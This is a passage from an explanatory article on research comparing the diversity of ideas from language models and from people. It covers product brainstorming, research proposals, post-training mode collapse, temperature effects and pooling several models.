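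The evidence for that division of labour is weaker than it looks. GPT-4o also read each student's solution and had to avoid it, which could spread its answers regardless of who had picked the problem. Random personas, which needed no human ideas, did slightly better. In both conditions, the model gets a different starting point each time. The starting points have to be relevant to the task, because the sonnets barely helped, but they need not be strange. A pool from varied students was more diverse than one from outlandish characters such as a Mars colonist and a sentient cloud, and both were more diverse than a pool from near-identical business students.

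When GPT-4o revised each idea twice to make it bolder, many of the ideas converged on the same features, particularly scents.

The choice of model matters as much as the prompt. With the brief alone, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.756 for diversity, and Gemini Pro 2.0 and DeepSeek R1 scored 0.752, not far below the students' 0.773. OpenAI's o3-mini scored only 0.495 because it proposed so many desk organisers. Newer models were not reliably more diverse, as GPT-4 Turbo outscored o3-mini despite coming out nine months earlier. The most recent model in the comparison dates from February 2025, so the ranking does not cover current systems.

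Because model ideas cost so little to generate, Terwiesch and colleagues also tested whether a larger pool would eventually cover all the students' ideas. For each of the 200 student ideas, they measured the distance to the closest GPT-4o idea. The average distance fell from 0.546 with 100 model ideas to 0.478 with 1,000. For the student idea that was hardest to match, it fell from 0.762 to 0.711.

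They describe this as approaching human-level coverage, which seems too strong. Ten times as many ideas reduced the average distance by only 12%. The test also doesn't measure how far a second class of students' ideas would have been from the first's. If that distance were about the same as GPT-4o's 0.48, GPT-4o would have matched human coverage, but if it were 0.30, GPT-4o would still be far from doing so.

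On average, the student ideas that the model missed were not worth having. The further a student's idea was from the nearest model idea, the less raters wanted to buy the product, with purchase intent about 3 percentage points lower for each extra 0.1 of distance. Raters also did not find the distant ideas significantly more novel. Students and GPT-4 produced the same number of ideas that were above the median on both purchase intent and novelty. GPT-4 produced more ideas that were appealing but familiar, while the students produced more that were unusual but unappealing.

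Polished writing doesn't fully explain GPT-4's better ratings. When the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the 200 student ideas in its own style, purchase intent rose by only 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. This is the strongest evidence in the product study against paying for a crowd. It rests on quick ratings by potential customers, though, and such ratings may undervalue unfamiliar products.

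### Research ideas

Research proposals are harder to write and judge than product pitches. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write ideas and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The reviewers judged the model's ideas more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible. The model worked inside a system built to generate ideas, so it had more help than an ordinary prompt gives.

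In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) asked instead what kinds of ideas models tend to produce. For each of 11,683 papers from leading machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications*, a language model identified the core idea and four to eight earlier studies that had probably led to it. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the titles and abstracts of those studies and each proposed an idea. In principle, the people and models therefore started from the same literature.

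Another model sorted every idea by its motivation and its method, with seven categories for each. One motivation is that two lines of work are disconnected and need a bridge, and one method is to combine existing approaches into a single one. The models relied heavily on both:

| | Published papers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation: build a bridge between lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
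| Method: combine or unify approaches | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |
| Effective number of motivations, out of 7 | 6.1 | 2.9 to 4.4 |
| Effective number of methods, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.1 to 5.5 |

The last two rows give the effective number of kinds, calculated from the entropies that Chen and colleagues report. Across thousands of topics, a typical model's reasons for doing research were about as varied as a pool of three or four equally common reasons.

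The wording of the proposals followed the same pattern. In a closer analysis of two of the models, "integrate" was the main verb in 34% of their ideas, compared with 2% of human ideas. Humans more often proposed replacing one faulty component, in 9% of their ideas compared with under 1% of the models'.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals scored as slightly more specific and less generic than the human ideas, but their motivations were much less varied. Turning on reasoning mode made the concentration worse, raising the share of bridge-building motivations from 50% to 71% in Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, and from 52% to 59% in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Providing summaries of the full papers did not reduce the concentration either.

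Two features of the comparison may exaggerate this gap. First, the prompt told models to look for gaps across the papers they had read, which encourages them to connect those papers. Chen and colleagues saw the same preference with other prompts, so the wording is probably not the whole explanation. Second, the human ideas come from published papers. The researchers may also have started by combining two things, then changed direction during months of work and peer review, while the models had one attempt. It would be fairer to compare the models' ideas with the researchers' first ideas.

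*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared pools of model-written proposals with papers that people published in 2026. Six models searched the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research and wrote the proposals. In the plainest condition, the prompt told a model only that it was a researcher in the area, and the model wrote 300 proposals.

To measure idea diversity, a judge model compared each proposal with the most similar ones in its pool, part by part (such as problem, motivation and approach), and gave more weight to the parts that rarely match. Human papers scored between 84% and 88%, while the models' pools in the plain condition mostly scored between 13% and 66%. The human pools contained between 1,136 and 5,188 papers, and an idea is more likely to have a close match in a larger pool, so the comparison probably favoured the models. Giving each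 session its own topic greatly narrowed the gap. The best case was K2 Horizon, which rose from 49% to 83% in machine learning systems, compared with 85% for human papers.

Larger pools did not help much. Zhong and colleagues expanded some pools from 300 proposals to between 3.8 and 17 times that size and counted how many parts of the human papers the proposals matched. The number of matches rose slowly and levelled off well below the level that human papers reach among themselves. Coverage was still improving at 1,000 ideas in the product study, but distance to the nearest idea is a looser measure than matching a specific approach. That distance cannot rise as a pool grows, and it falls even if a new idea is only slightly closer.

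### Where the pattern does not hold

On short tasks and product ideas, one model's individual answers usually match or beat the average person's, but its pool of answers is less varied than a crowd's. The clearest exception for individual ideas is in research. In a study by Zhong and colleagues, eleven reviewers scored 96 proposals by models and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing the source of each. The proposals averaged 39 out of 100 overall, against 49 for the papers. The gap in expected success was wider, at 50 against 71.

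Some of this may be bias, because the reviewers correctly identified 86% of the proposals as written by AI. The models were also mostly small or inexpensive. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, outscored the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution but not on expected success. The proposals that resembled no human paper had the lowest expected success. Similarly, in the product study, customers least wanted the human ideas that no model came near. Si, Yang and Hashimoto's result has also weakened because, as Zhong and colleagues note, the models' early advantage narrowed once researchers carried out the ideas.

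Exceptions are rarer for the diversity of the pool. GPT-3's uses for objects were only slightly more alike than people's, and GPT-4 Turbo's product ideas came within 0.02 of the students' in diversity. Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025), in *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models*, found only minor differences in uniqueness between the answers of 24 people and 24 models, but that pool mixed many models. In a study covered by heise online's *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group*, however, the answers of 22 models were much more alike than those of more than 100 people.

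## Why do separate answers from one model resemble each other?

Separate answers from one model resemble each other partly because every session draws on the same knowledge, whereas people who answer a brief separately draw on different knowledge (knowledge partitioning). The rest of the resemblance comes from how developers train the model and how it writes.

### Many writers, one distribution

Developers usually make a chatbot in two steps. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The resulting base model can continue a passage but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

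Pretraining scores the model's predictions over the whole collection of texts, so the model learns the overall mixture of what people write, as Deng and colleagues point out. A birdwatcher's texts make bird-related ideas only slightly more likely in every session.

Combining many writers' ideas in one model should not, by itself, make its separate answers alike, because drawing one answer from the mixture is like picking a writer at random. Suppose 1,000 writers each have a different favourite idea and a model gives each idea a 1 in 1,000 chance. A hundred fresh sessions would produce about 95 different ideas, nearly as many as 100 of the writers would.

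So something must also shift the mixture toward its most common ideas. Because the ideas are merged in one model, any such shift affects every session at once, whereas a habit that one person develops doesn't affect the other 99 people in a crowd.

The wording of a request can make a model's answers more alike even before post-training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, had three base models complete metaphors on five topics. Given only an opening such as "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, compared time to varied things, including a rubber band and a worm. With "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of its metaphors about time used a river. With the same addition, the small base models OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of their answers, respectively.

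A likely reason is that text following an opening in the style of a helpful assistant tends to be conventional. The base model can produce both the wide and the narrow range of answers, depending on the opening. Some of the variety under the bare prompt may be noise, though, because base models often drift off topic.

### What reward training does to the odds

Post-training often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers then collect comparisons between pairs of answers and train the model to produce answers that raters prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first build a reward model, a program that scores answers by predicting raters' preferences. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses the comparisons without a separate reward model. Some developers add a stage that rewards answers a program can verify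 as correct, such as solutions to maths problems.

If training maximised the average reward and nothing else, the best policy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

objective = average reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of new × ln(new / old) over all possible answers, where "new" and "old" are an answer's probabilities after and before training. It is 0 if nothing has changed. The number β sets how much the penalty counts. The distribution that maximises this objective has a simple form:

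new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". You multiply each old probability by its exponential factor, then divide by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1. For three possible answers and β = 0.25:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| exp(reward / 0.25) | 54.6 | 7.4 | 1 |
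| Old probability × factor | 27.3 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| New probability | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The effective number of answers falls from 2.8 to 1.4, so the penalty preserves some variety, but not much. On the objective, leaving the probabilities unchanged would score 0.65, always giving answer A would score 0.83, and the mixture in the bottom row scores 0.85.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) uses this formula to explain mode collapse, a model's tendency to give a few typical answers far more often than the spread of its training text would suggest. Equal increases in reward multiply an answer's relative probability by equal factors, which grow as the penalty weakens, so a weak penalty can leave effectively one answer. A training algorithm that works perfectly will then produce mode collapse, because the collapsed distribution maximizes the objective.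 *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the reward term, which the penalty only opposes.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula and concludes, more hopefully, that the model cannot collapse completely, because every answer that had some probability before training keeps some afterwards. That is true, but it doesn't help much with an ensemble of ordinary size. Answer C keeps a probability of about 0.7%, so roughly half of all ensembles of 100 sessions would not contain it.

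A slight majority among raters is also enough to create a reward gap that training amplifies, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. In the standard model of preferences, if 55% of raters prefer one answer to another, the gap between the rewards is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. If both answers were equally likely before training and β is 0.05, the formula gives the preferred answer 98% of the probability after training.

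Real training stops short of the optimum and uses imperfect rewards, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

### Raters like what is familiar

If all the good answers earned the same reward, the exponential factors would cancel out and the answers would keep their old proportions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this rarely happens, because people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to read. They call this typicality bias, and they model the reward as the answer's true quality plus α × ln(old probability), where α is the strength of the bias. Putting that into the formula gives

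new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × exp(quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose the three answers in the table are equally good, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. Then γ is 3, and the shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, so the most common answer gains share only because it was already the most common.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used a public dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores and measured how probable each answer was under two large base models. The more probable answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings, with an estimated α of 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for the other.

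This is decent evidence that raters favour typical text, but the pairs match only on correctness. One answer in a pair can still be clearer or better organised, which might make it both more probable and more helpful, so part of what the test counts as bias could be quality. The fitted weights also use the probability per token, not of the whole answer, so they do not give a value of γ for real models.

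### Comparing models before and after post-training

Unlike most companies, the developers of Olmo 3, an open model family, published intermediate versions of their models as well as the finished ones. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 of these versions to find where diversity changes during training. The researchers gave each version 15 kinds of task, from summaries to stories, collected 16 answers to every prompt, and measured the average embedding distance between the answers. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

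| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reward for checkable answers | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (skips the first two stages) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its diversity when it learned from about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think version and regained some diversity by learning from examples by a broader set of models, then lost it again during DPO. Both ended up with about a third of the original diversity.

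The answers lost variety in meaning more than in wording. On creative writing, the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, while the variety of words and phrases rose sharply. A reader skimming the stories might well miss how similar they are.

Post-training reduced variety, but an AI judge preferred the stories by the Think and Instruct versions to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the variety in stories but won only about half of its comparisons. On tasks with correct answers, some of the variety disappeared because the models made fewer errors. Karouzos and colleagues found that less than 10% of the drop in variety on one programming test remained when they counted only correct answers, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions. Strategy ideas have no answer key, so it is harder to separate a loss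 of bad ideas from a loss of good ones.

Other studies find that diversity falls at different stages of training. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that DPO reduced diversity much more than supervised fine-tuning did in older OLMo models. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured diversity by how hard it is for a language model to predict each answer from the earlier ones, rather than with embeddings, and found a fall at every stage of OLMo 2. Fortier and colleagues found that answers in both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning and became only modestly more similar later. Karouzos and colleagues argue that the training data largely determine when diversity collapses, which could explain why these results differ.

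Supervised fine-tuning does not have to narrow the range of a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' answers vary more than the target data, and that fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variation.

Fine-tuning may strengthen a model's existing favourite ideas more easily than it adds new ones. Fortier and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples, 30 metaphors on unrelated topics, and one planted metaphor for each test topic. When the planted metaphor was already the model's most common one, it appeared in 48% to 92% of answers. When it was the sixth most common, it appeared in only 1% to 12%. New metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, did not take hold at all.

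Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning amplifies convergence but cannot introduce it is too strong, because five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor about time were enough to teach a model the metaphor. Commercial training sets can repeat a pattern far more often. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's stock story, with a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

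Training can also remove a model's ability to give other answers, beyond changing which answer it gives by default. Dierking and colleagues trained three models to favour one side of everyday value conflicts, such as individual choice against the wishes of the group. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon picked that side on nearly all unseen questions. With more training, they also lost the ability to answer from the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer expressed it. This training was deliberately one-sided and much harsher than what a normal product gets, but the result is a reason not to assume that the right prompt can always bring out an unusual answer.

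### Each idea shapes the next

The causes described so far would make even the first ideas from separate sessions similar. A second process, fixation, occurs within a single list and also affects people. Deng and colleagues review decades of experiments in which early ideas or examples constrained later ones. Product developers who had seen existing products proposed fewer ideas, and less novel ones. People borrowed from examples even after being told not to, and experts were more prone to fixation than novices.

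Psychologists offer two explanations for fixation, the tendency to stay close to earlier ideas. Bringing some items to mind can make related items harder to recall, and people can reuse an example without noticing. Neither applies to a model in the same form, but a model predicts each word from the text so far, including its own earlier ideas. If the first fitness product is a smart device that tracks progress, a second device with sensors and an app becomes more likely to come next. A persona also stays in the text, so Deng and colleagues predict that personas will increase fixation within each list.

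A model's ideas can also vary more when it can see its earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a joke about coffee. Five separate requests return the same pun about a mugging, since each returns the most likely joke. A request for five jokes returns five different ones, because lists in the training text rarely repeat an item. This fits the product experiment, where GPT-4o's pool of ideas was least varied when each session produced only one.

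### Why a higher temperature changes the words more than the ideas

Raising the temperature flattens the odds, but it may not restore the original shares because the software applies it to one token at a time. With γ at 3, as in the example above, a temperature of 3 would restore them exactly if it were applied to whole answers.

Suppose that after the words "Time is a", a model gives "river" a probability of 90%, "thief" 6% and "weaver" 4%. At a temperature of 1.5, "river" still has about 78%, and it falls to half only at a temperature of about 4. Many of the later word choices hardly affect the idea, such as whether the river flows, runs or carries us along. A moderate increase in temperature therefore produces many new sentences that still compare time to a river.

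A large increase in the randomness of word choice makes the text incoherent before it makes the ideas more varied. If each word has a 1% chance of derailing the answer, about 45% of 60-word answers will go wrong somewhere. At 3%, about 84% will.

When Deng and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 1.0 to 1.5, its fitness ideas went from 22 categories to 23 and from 89 category combinations to 97, still far fewer than the 208 combinations that people covered. At 2.0, GPT-4o produced garbled text. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), which studied conversations between models, found no simple relationship between temperature and variety in meaning. Dong and Yakura tested temperatures up to 2.0 for two of their models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted no setting above 1.0.

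*The Price of Format* (2025), however, found that higher temperatures reliably increased variety in meaning as well as wording. The gains were much smaller when the prompt used a full chat template, the set of hidden markers that chatbots normally put around each message.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) raised the temperature to 2.0 using min-p, a sampling method that keeps the text readable by discarding words far less likely than the top choice. Still, 61% of pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this result gives little evidence about temperature or sampling in general, because min-p showed no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling in its own inventors' human evaluations.

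The clearest comparison with people comes from an experiment with one-word answers. In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) used 490 cue words. About 100 people had responded to each cue with the first words that came to mind. The researchers gave every cue to three models 100 times and counted the different first answers.

| | Different answers per cue, temperature 1 | Different answers per cue, temperature 2 |
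|---|---|---|
| People | 38.4 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 14.5 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.4 | 2.6 |

When answers are single words, a different wording is usually a different idea, so raising the temperature should diversify ideas most here. It did increase diversity in the two smaller models, but by adding answers that people seldom or never give. Mistral's score for how typical its answers are of people fell from 1.50 to 0.63, compared with 1.67 for the human pool. Qwen gave its first choice such a high probability that temperature barely mattered.

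### Are models only copying a human habit?

These explanations assume that models give a narrower range of answers than the people they learned from. Jiang and colleagues collected metaphors about time from 43 models, and the river appeared in 90.2% of the metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the river may simply be a human favourite. Even identical answers are weak evidence on their own that models are narrower, since many people would complete "as busy as a" with the same word.

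Unlike the metaphors, the word associations include a human comparison. When given "beach", 47% of people answered "sand", while Qwen gave that answer every time. Qwen also scored 2.56 for typicality, compared with 1.67 for the human pool, which means that it mostly gave the answer most common among people and left out the rest. This is what one would expect if training had sharpened a real human tendency.

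The results for the other two models are less clear-cut. "Sand" made up 49% of Mistral's answers to "beach", almost exactly the human rate, and only 31% of Llama's. But people gave 30 different answers, compared with 17 from Mistral and 4 from Llama. A model can give the most common human answer about as often as people do, or less often, and still miss most of the less common answers, which are the ones a crowd is useful for.

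Two of Fortier and colleagues' results also count against pure copying. The same base model compared time to many things after a bare opening but to a river after an assistant's greeting, so how much its answers converge depends on the style of the request as well as the subject. In a preliminary analysis, a comparison's frequency in the pretraining text did not by itself predict which comparison the model would converge on.

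This evidence doesn't settle the river example. Rodriguez and colleagues tested three fairly small models that had already been post-trained, and a quick association is very different from a considered metaphor or a product idea.

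## Does pooling several different models widen the range?

If sessions of one model resemble each other because each idea has the same odds of appearing in every session, using several models with different odds may widen the range. Suppose a model produces a certain unusual idea in 1 session out of 1,000. A hundred sessions then have about a 10% chance of producing it at least once. If the 100 sessions are split equally among four models, and one of the other three produces the idea in 5% of its sessions, the chance rises to about 72%. If all four produce it equally rarely, splitting the sessions changes nothing. The value of mixing models therefore depends on how much they differ in which ideas they produce often and which they produce rarely.

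### Seven models and a hundred people

In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett gave three creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. *PNAS Nexus* published the study in March 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*. It appears to be the 22-model comparison that heise online covered. The figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

One test asks for ten unrelated nouns, and another asks for up to ten uses for an everyday object, here a book, fork, table, hammer or pair of trousers. The third, Forward Flow, gives a starting word such as "candle" and asks for the next word that comes to mind, then the next, for about 20 words. Wenger and Kenett turned each participant's whole answer into one embedding and measured the distance between every two participants. For the main comparison they kept seven models, each from a different company, so that similarities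 between models from the same company would not exaggerate how alike the models were.

| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated nouns | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' answers were closer together than people's on every test, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations. Individually, the models scored slightly higher than people for originality on the uses and the nouns, and slightly lower on the word chains. Chatbot use probably doesn't explain the human figures, because answers that other researchers had collected in person before language models became popular were about as varied.

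Some of the gap comes from the form of the answers. The models' first lists of uses were wordier than people's, so Wenger and Kenett rewrote the prompt until the lengths roughly matched. This raised the distance between models only from 0.427 to 0.459. When they kept only the one-word uses, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. The models' answers were still closer together, which supports Wenger and Kenett's conclusion that the substance of the answers differs. But the gap was half its earlier size, 0.14 instead of 0.28.

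The instructions also differed slightly, asking people for "creative uses" of the object but models only for "uses". When Wenger and Kenett told the models to be as novel, original and bold as possible, the distance between the models rose to 0.576, which closes about 40% of the gap with people. They describe this as a small improvement, but it seems worth having because it only requires changing the prompt. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised the distance, to 0.492, so creativity isn't the only thing that affects the score.

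If each company's models had distinct habits, models from the same company should resemble each other more than models from different companies do. Wenger and Kenett tested this by comparing five versions of Meta's Llama with the seven unrelated models on uses for ten objects. The average distance was 0.441 among the Llamas and 0.445 among the unrelated models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They argue that the Llamas do tend to be closer, as the full distribution shows, but that a few outlying pairs hide this in the average. Even so, replacing the five Llamas with models from different companies would have added almost no variety on this test.

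In Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, seven models from 2024 gave less varied answers than 102 people did. Wenger concludes that switching models will basically not take people in different creative directions. That goes further than the data, because the study didn't compare any model with itself and so can't show whether seven models vary more than one model asked seven times. Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu also found that a mixed pool of 24 models differed only slightly from 24 people in uniqueness, which is a reason not to treat the size of the gap between models and people as settled.

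### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang and colleagues did ask each model the same thing repeatedly, collecting 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests. The requests, for things like a motto or a product description, came from a collection of about 26,000 that real users had typed into a chatbot. The study tested more than 70 models and analysed 25 of them in detail.

In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Answers from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had an average similarity of 0.82 to those from one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 to those from GPT-4o. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, though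 Alibaba makes both.

Jiang and colleagues warn that an ensemble of models may therefore lack real diversity. They suggest that companies may share sources of training data or train on text that other models wrote, but did not test either explanation. Olmo 3's developers did train it on text from other models. Wenger offers a simpler explanation, that companies train on the same internet with the same goal.

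Similarities between companies' reward models could also contribute. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments of answers to open-ended requests and compared them with the scores of six reward models. The scores followed human ratings less closely when people thought the answers were about equally good. If different companies' reward models favor the same answers in such cases, training will push the companies' models toward those answers. The study did not check whether the reward models agree in these cases.

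The best-known part of the paper is a chart of metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues compressed the embeddings of 1,250 metaphors to two dimensions and saw two groups, one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. They first called these two primary clusters, but the revised version calls them "two visually prominent regions". This is a weaker claim, because reducing the data to two dimensions can make separate groups overlap.

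### How much of the likeness survives a fair baseline?

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the cluster claim on their 750 new metaphors about time, and on 2,150 metaphors from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues shared with them. A two-dimensional chart preserved about a third of the variation in the new data and 18% to 19% in the shared data. Across the 12 topics they tried, 60 to 110 dimensions were needed to preserve 90% of the variation in the new data, so the chart is a poor guide to the number of groups.

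Labeling each answer by its metaphor for time describes the pool better. The river dominates both sets. In the new answers, the next most common metaphors were a sculptor (18.4%), a pickpocket (16.4%) and a weaver (13.6%), though some answers offered several metaphors. In the shared data, a thief came second with 4.5%, and weaving had only 3.3%. So there is one dominant idea and many rare ones.

This corrects the description but doesn't make the pool look more diverse, because the answers that each used only one metaphor were less varied than if they had been split evenly between two. The clustering results are also weaker evidence against Jiang and colleagues than the labels are. When Schaeffer and colleagues drew samples of 750 from the shared data, to match the size of their own, one clustering method found 16 to 18 groups, but the other two found one to three.

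The tail depends heavily on a few models that answer in an unusual format. Of the 37 comparisons in the new data, 26 appeared only in answers that offered a menu of metaphors. Three Google models gave menus in 82% to 86% of their answers, and the five OpenAI models never did. In the shared data, 66 of 144 comparisons came only from QwQ-32B-Preview, a Qwen model that wrote long brainstorming lists. Without it, the effective number fell from 7.11 to 2.05. One unusual model can therefore add a lot to a pool, but the others might have produced many of the same comparisons if asked for a list.

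The other dispute is over how to interpret a similarity of 0.8. Different ideas for the same request already score just above 0.7, so Schaeffer and colleagues counted how often such pairs pass 0.8. Depending on how they separated the ideas, 20% or 32% did. Jiang and colleagues found 61% at a temperature of 2.0. That is roughly two to three times the rate for different ideas, but the gap is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

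That 61% describes repeated answers from the same model. For an ensemble, the average similarities between models are more relevant. The lowest is 0.71, about the same as for pairs of different ideas, while the closest models average 0.82, clearly above that level. Much of the range from 0.71 to 0.82 could reflect shared topic and style. Similarity scores can't reliably show whether an individual pair shares an idea, because a pair with the same idea scores higher than a pair with different ideas only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

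Another of Jiang and colleagues' measures suggests that models are not interchangeable. For each request, they found the 50 most similar answers among the 1,250 from all 25 models and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. If each model's answers were distinct from every other model's, the count would be one. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, the 50 would behave like a random draw, which would miss any given model about 12.5% of the time and include about 21.9 models on average (25 × 0.875). Eight is closer to the count for fully distinct models than to the count for interchangeable ones. Schaeffer and colleagues treat 21.9 as a rough guide, since the most similar answers are not a random draw.

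Since neither study has human answers to the same requests, the excess similarity doesn't show that models repeat themselves more than people would.

### What fifteen models add to one

Measured by Rao's Q, mixing models increased diversity in the metaphor data far more than sampling one model more often would have. The score was about 0.19 within one model and 0.34 in the pool of all 15. Taking 750 answers from a typical model would have raised its expected score only from 0.191 to about 0.195, because drawing more often doesn't change how far apart two draws tend to be.

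However, a mixture is never less diverse than its average model on this measure, because the part of Q that comes from differences between models is never negative. A manager also wants the mixture to be more diverse than the best single model, which is harder to achieve. Among the product ideas of Terwiesch and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's were 0.756 apart on average and o3-mini's were 0.495. In an equal mixture, half of all pairs would come from different models. Those pairs would have to be about 0.89 apart for the mixture to be more diverse than GPT-4 Turbo alone, but two students' ideas were only 0.77 apart. Adding o3-mini would therefore almost certainly lower the average distance, even if it contributed some new products.

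The part for differences between models can also mislead. Schaeffer and colleagues represent each model by its centre, the average embedding of its 50 answers, and measure how far apart the centres lie. If one model's ideas are split evenly between the north and south of a map, and another's between the east and west, their centres coincide. The measured difference is then zero, although the models share no ideas. Conversely, two models may both compare time to a river but have centres far apart because one writes a single sentence and the other an annotated list.

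The results for the topic of time suggest that the second error matters. Q more than doubled, from 0.144 within models to 0.301 in the pool, the largest proportional gain among the 12 topics. Yet four-fifths of the pooled answers compared time to a river, so the additional models must have contributed mostly different ways of writing about the same comparison.

Among answers with a single metaphor about time, the pool of 15 models had an effective number of 1.86 ideas. Dividing this by the average within each model gives the equivalent number of models with no ideas in common. Each model has at least one idea, so the result is at most 1.86, compared with 15 if the models had shared no ideas.

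Answers about time are unusually concentrated. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 100 answers on each topic, the effective number ranged from about 1.6 for metaphors about change and time to 4.9 for nature, with an average of 3.3. These labels leave out the rare ideas that someone might want an ensemble for. The 15 models also all came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. A pool with models from more companies could have a wider range, but the 43 open-weight models in the shared data, whose files anyone can download, used the river metaphor even more often.

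Schaeffer and colleagues also tried five reworded prompts, including one that asked for a startling image from a poet's persona. All five raised the diversity of the pooled embeddings, and the poet prompt raised Q from 0.34 to 0.44. It also cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to 34%, but did not significantly raise the number of distinct ideas. The gain in diversity came from more variety within each model. The distance between the models' centres stayed about the same, with four of the five prompts reducing it slightly.

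### Are newer models more alike?

If companies' models are converging, an ensemble that is wide today could be narrower in a few years. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026), Patel, Crossman and colleagues, including Wenger, tested 68 models that 12 companies released between March 2023 and July 2026. They divided the releases into nine successive periods and measured the distance between answers from different companies' models within each period.

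For lists of unusual uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. For Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Some companies release many more models than others, so the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time choosing one model at random from each company in each period. The trend was downward every time. The human lists of uses in Wenger and Kenett's study were 0.74 apart with the same embedding software, though the objects and instructions differed.

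The fall for unusual uses is substantial, but its cause is unclear. Each model answered each request only once, so the data cannot show whether models from different companies became more alike or each model became more predictable. The embedding of a whole list also reflects its length and layout, so the fall may come from newer models formatting their lists more similarly. The fall on everyday requests, about 0.02 over three years, is too small to matter much to someone assembling an ensemble now.

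### Letting the models talk to each other

In many systems that combine models, several agents (model sessions that exchange messages) discuss a problem and agree on an answer. Hu and colleagues, some of them at Microsoft Research Asia, compared such teams with human ones in a large study. They recruited 462 people, who worked in 114 teams of three or six. Each team had up to 12 minutes per problem and submitted one solution. The problems included plastic waste, staff leaving a company, and an imaginary pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry".

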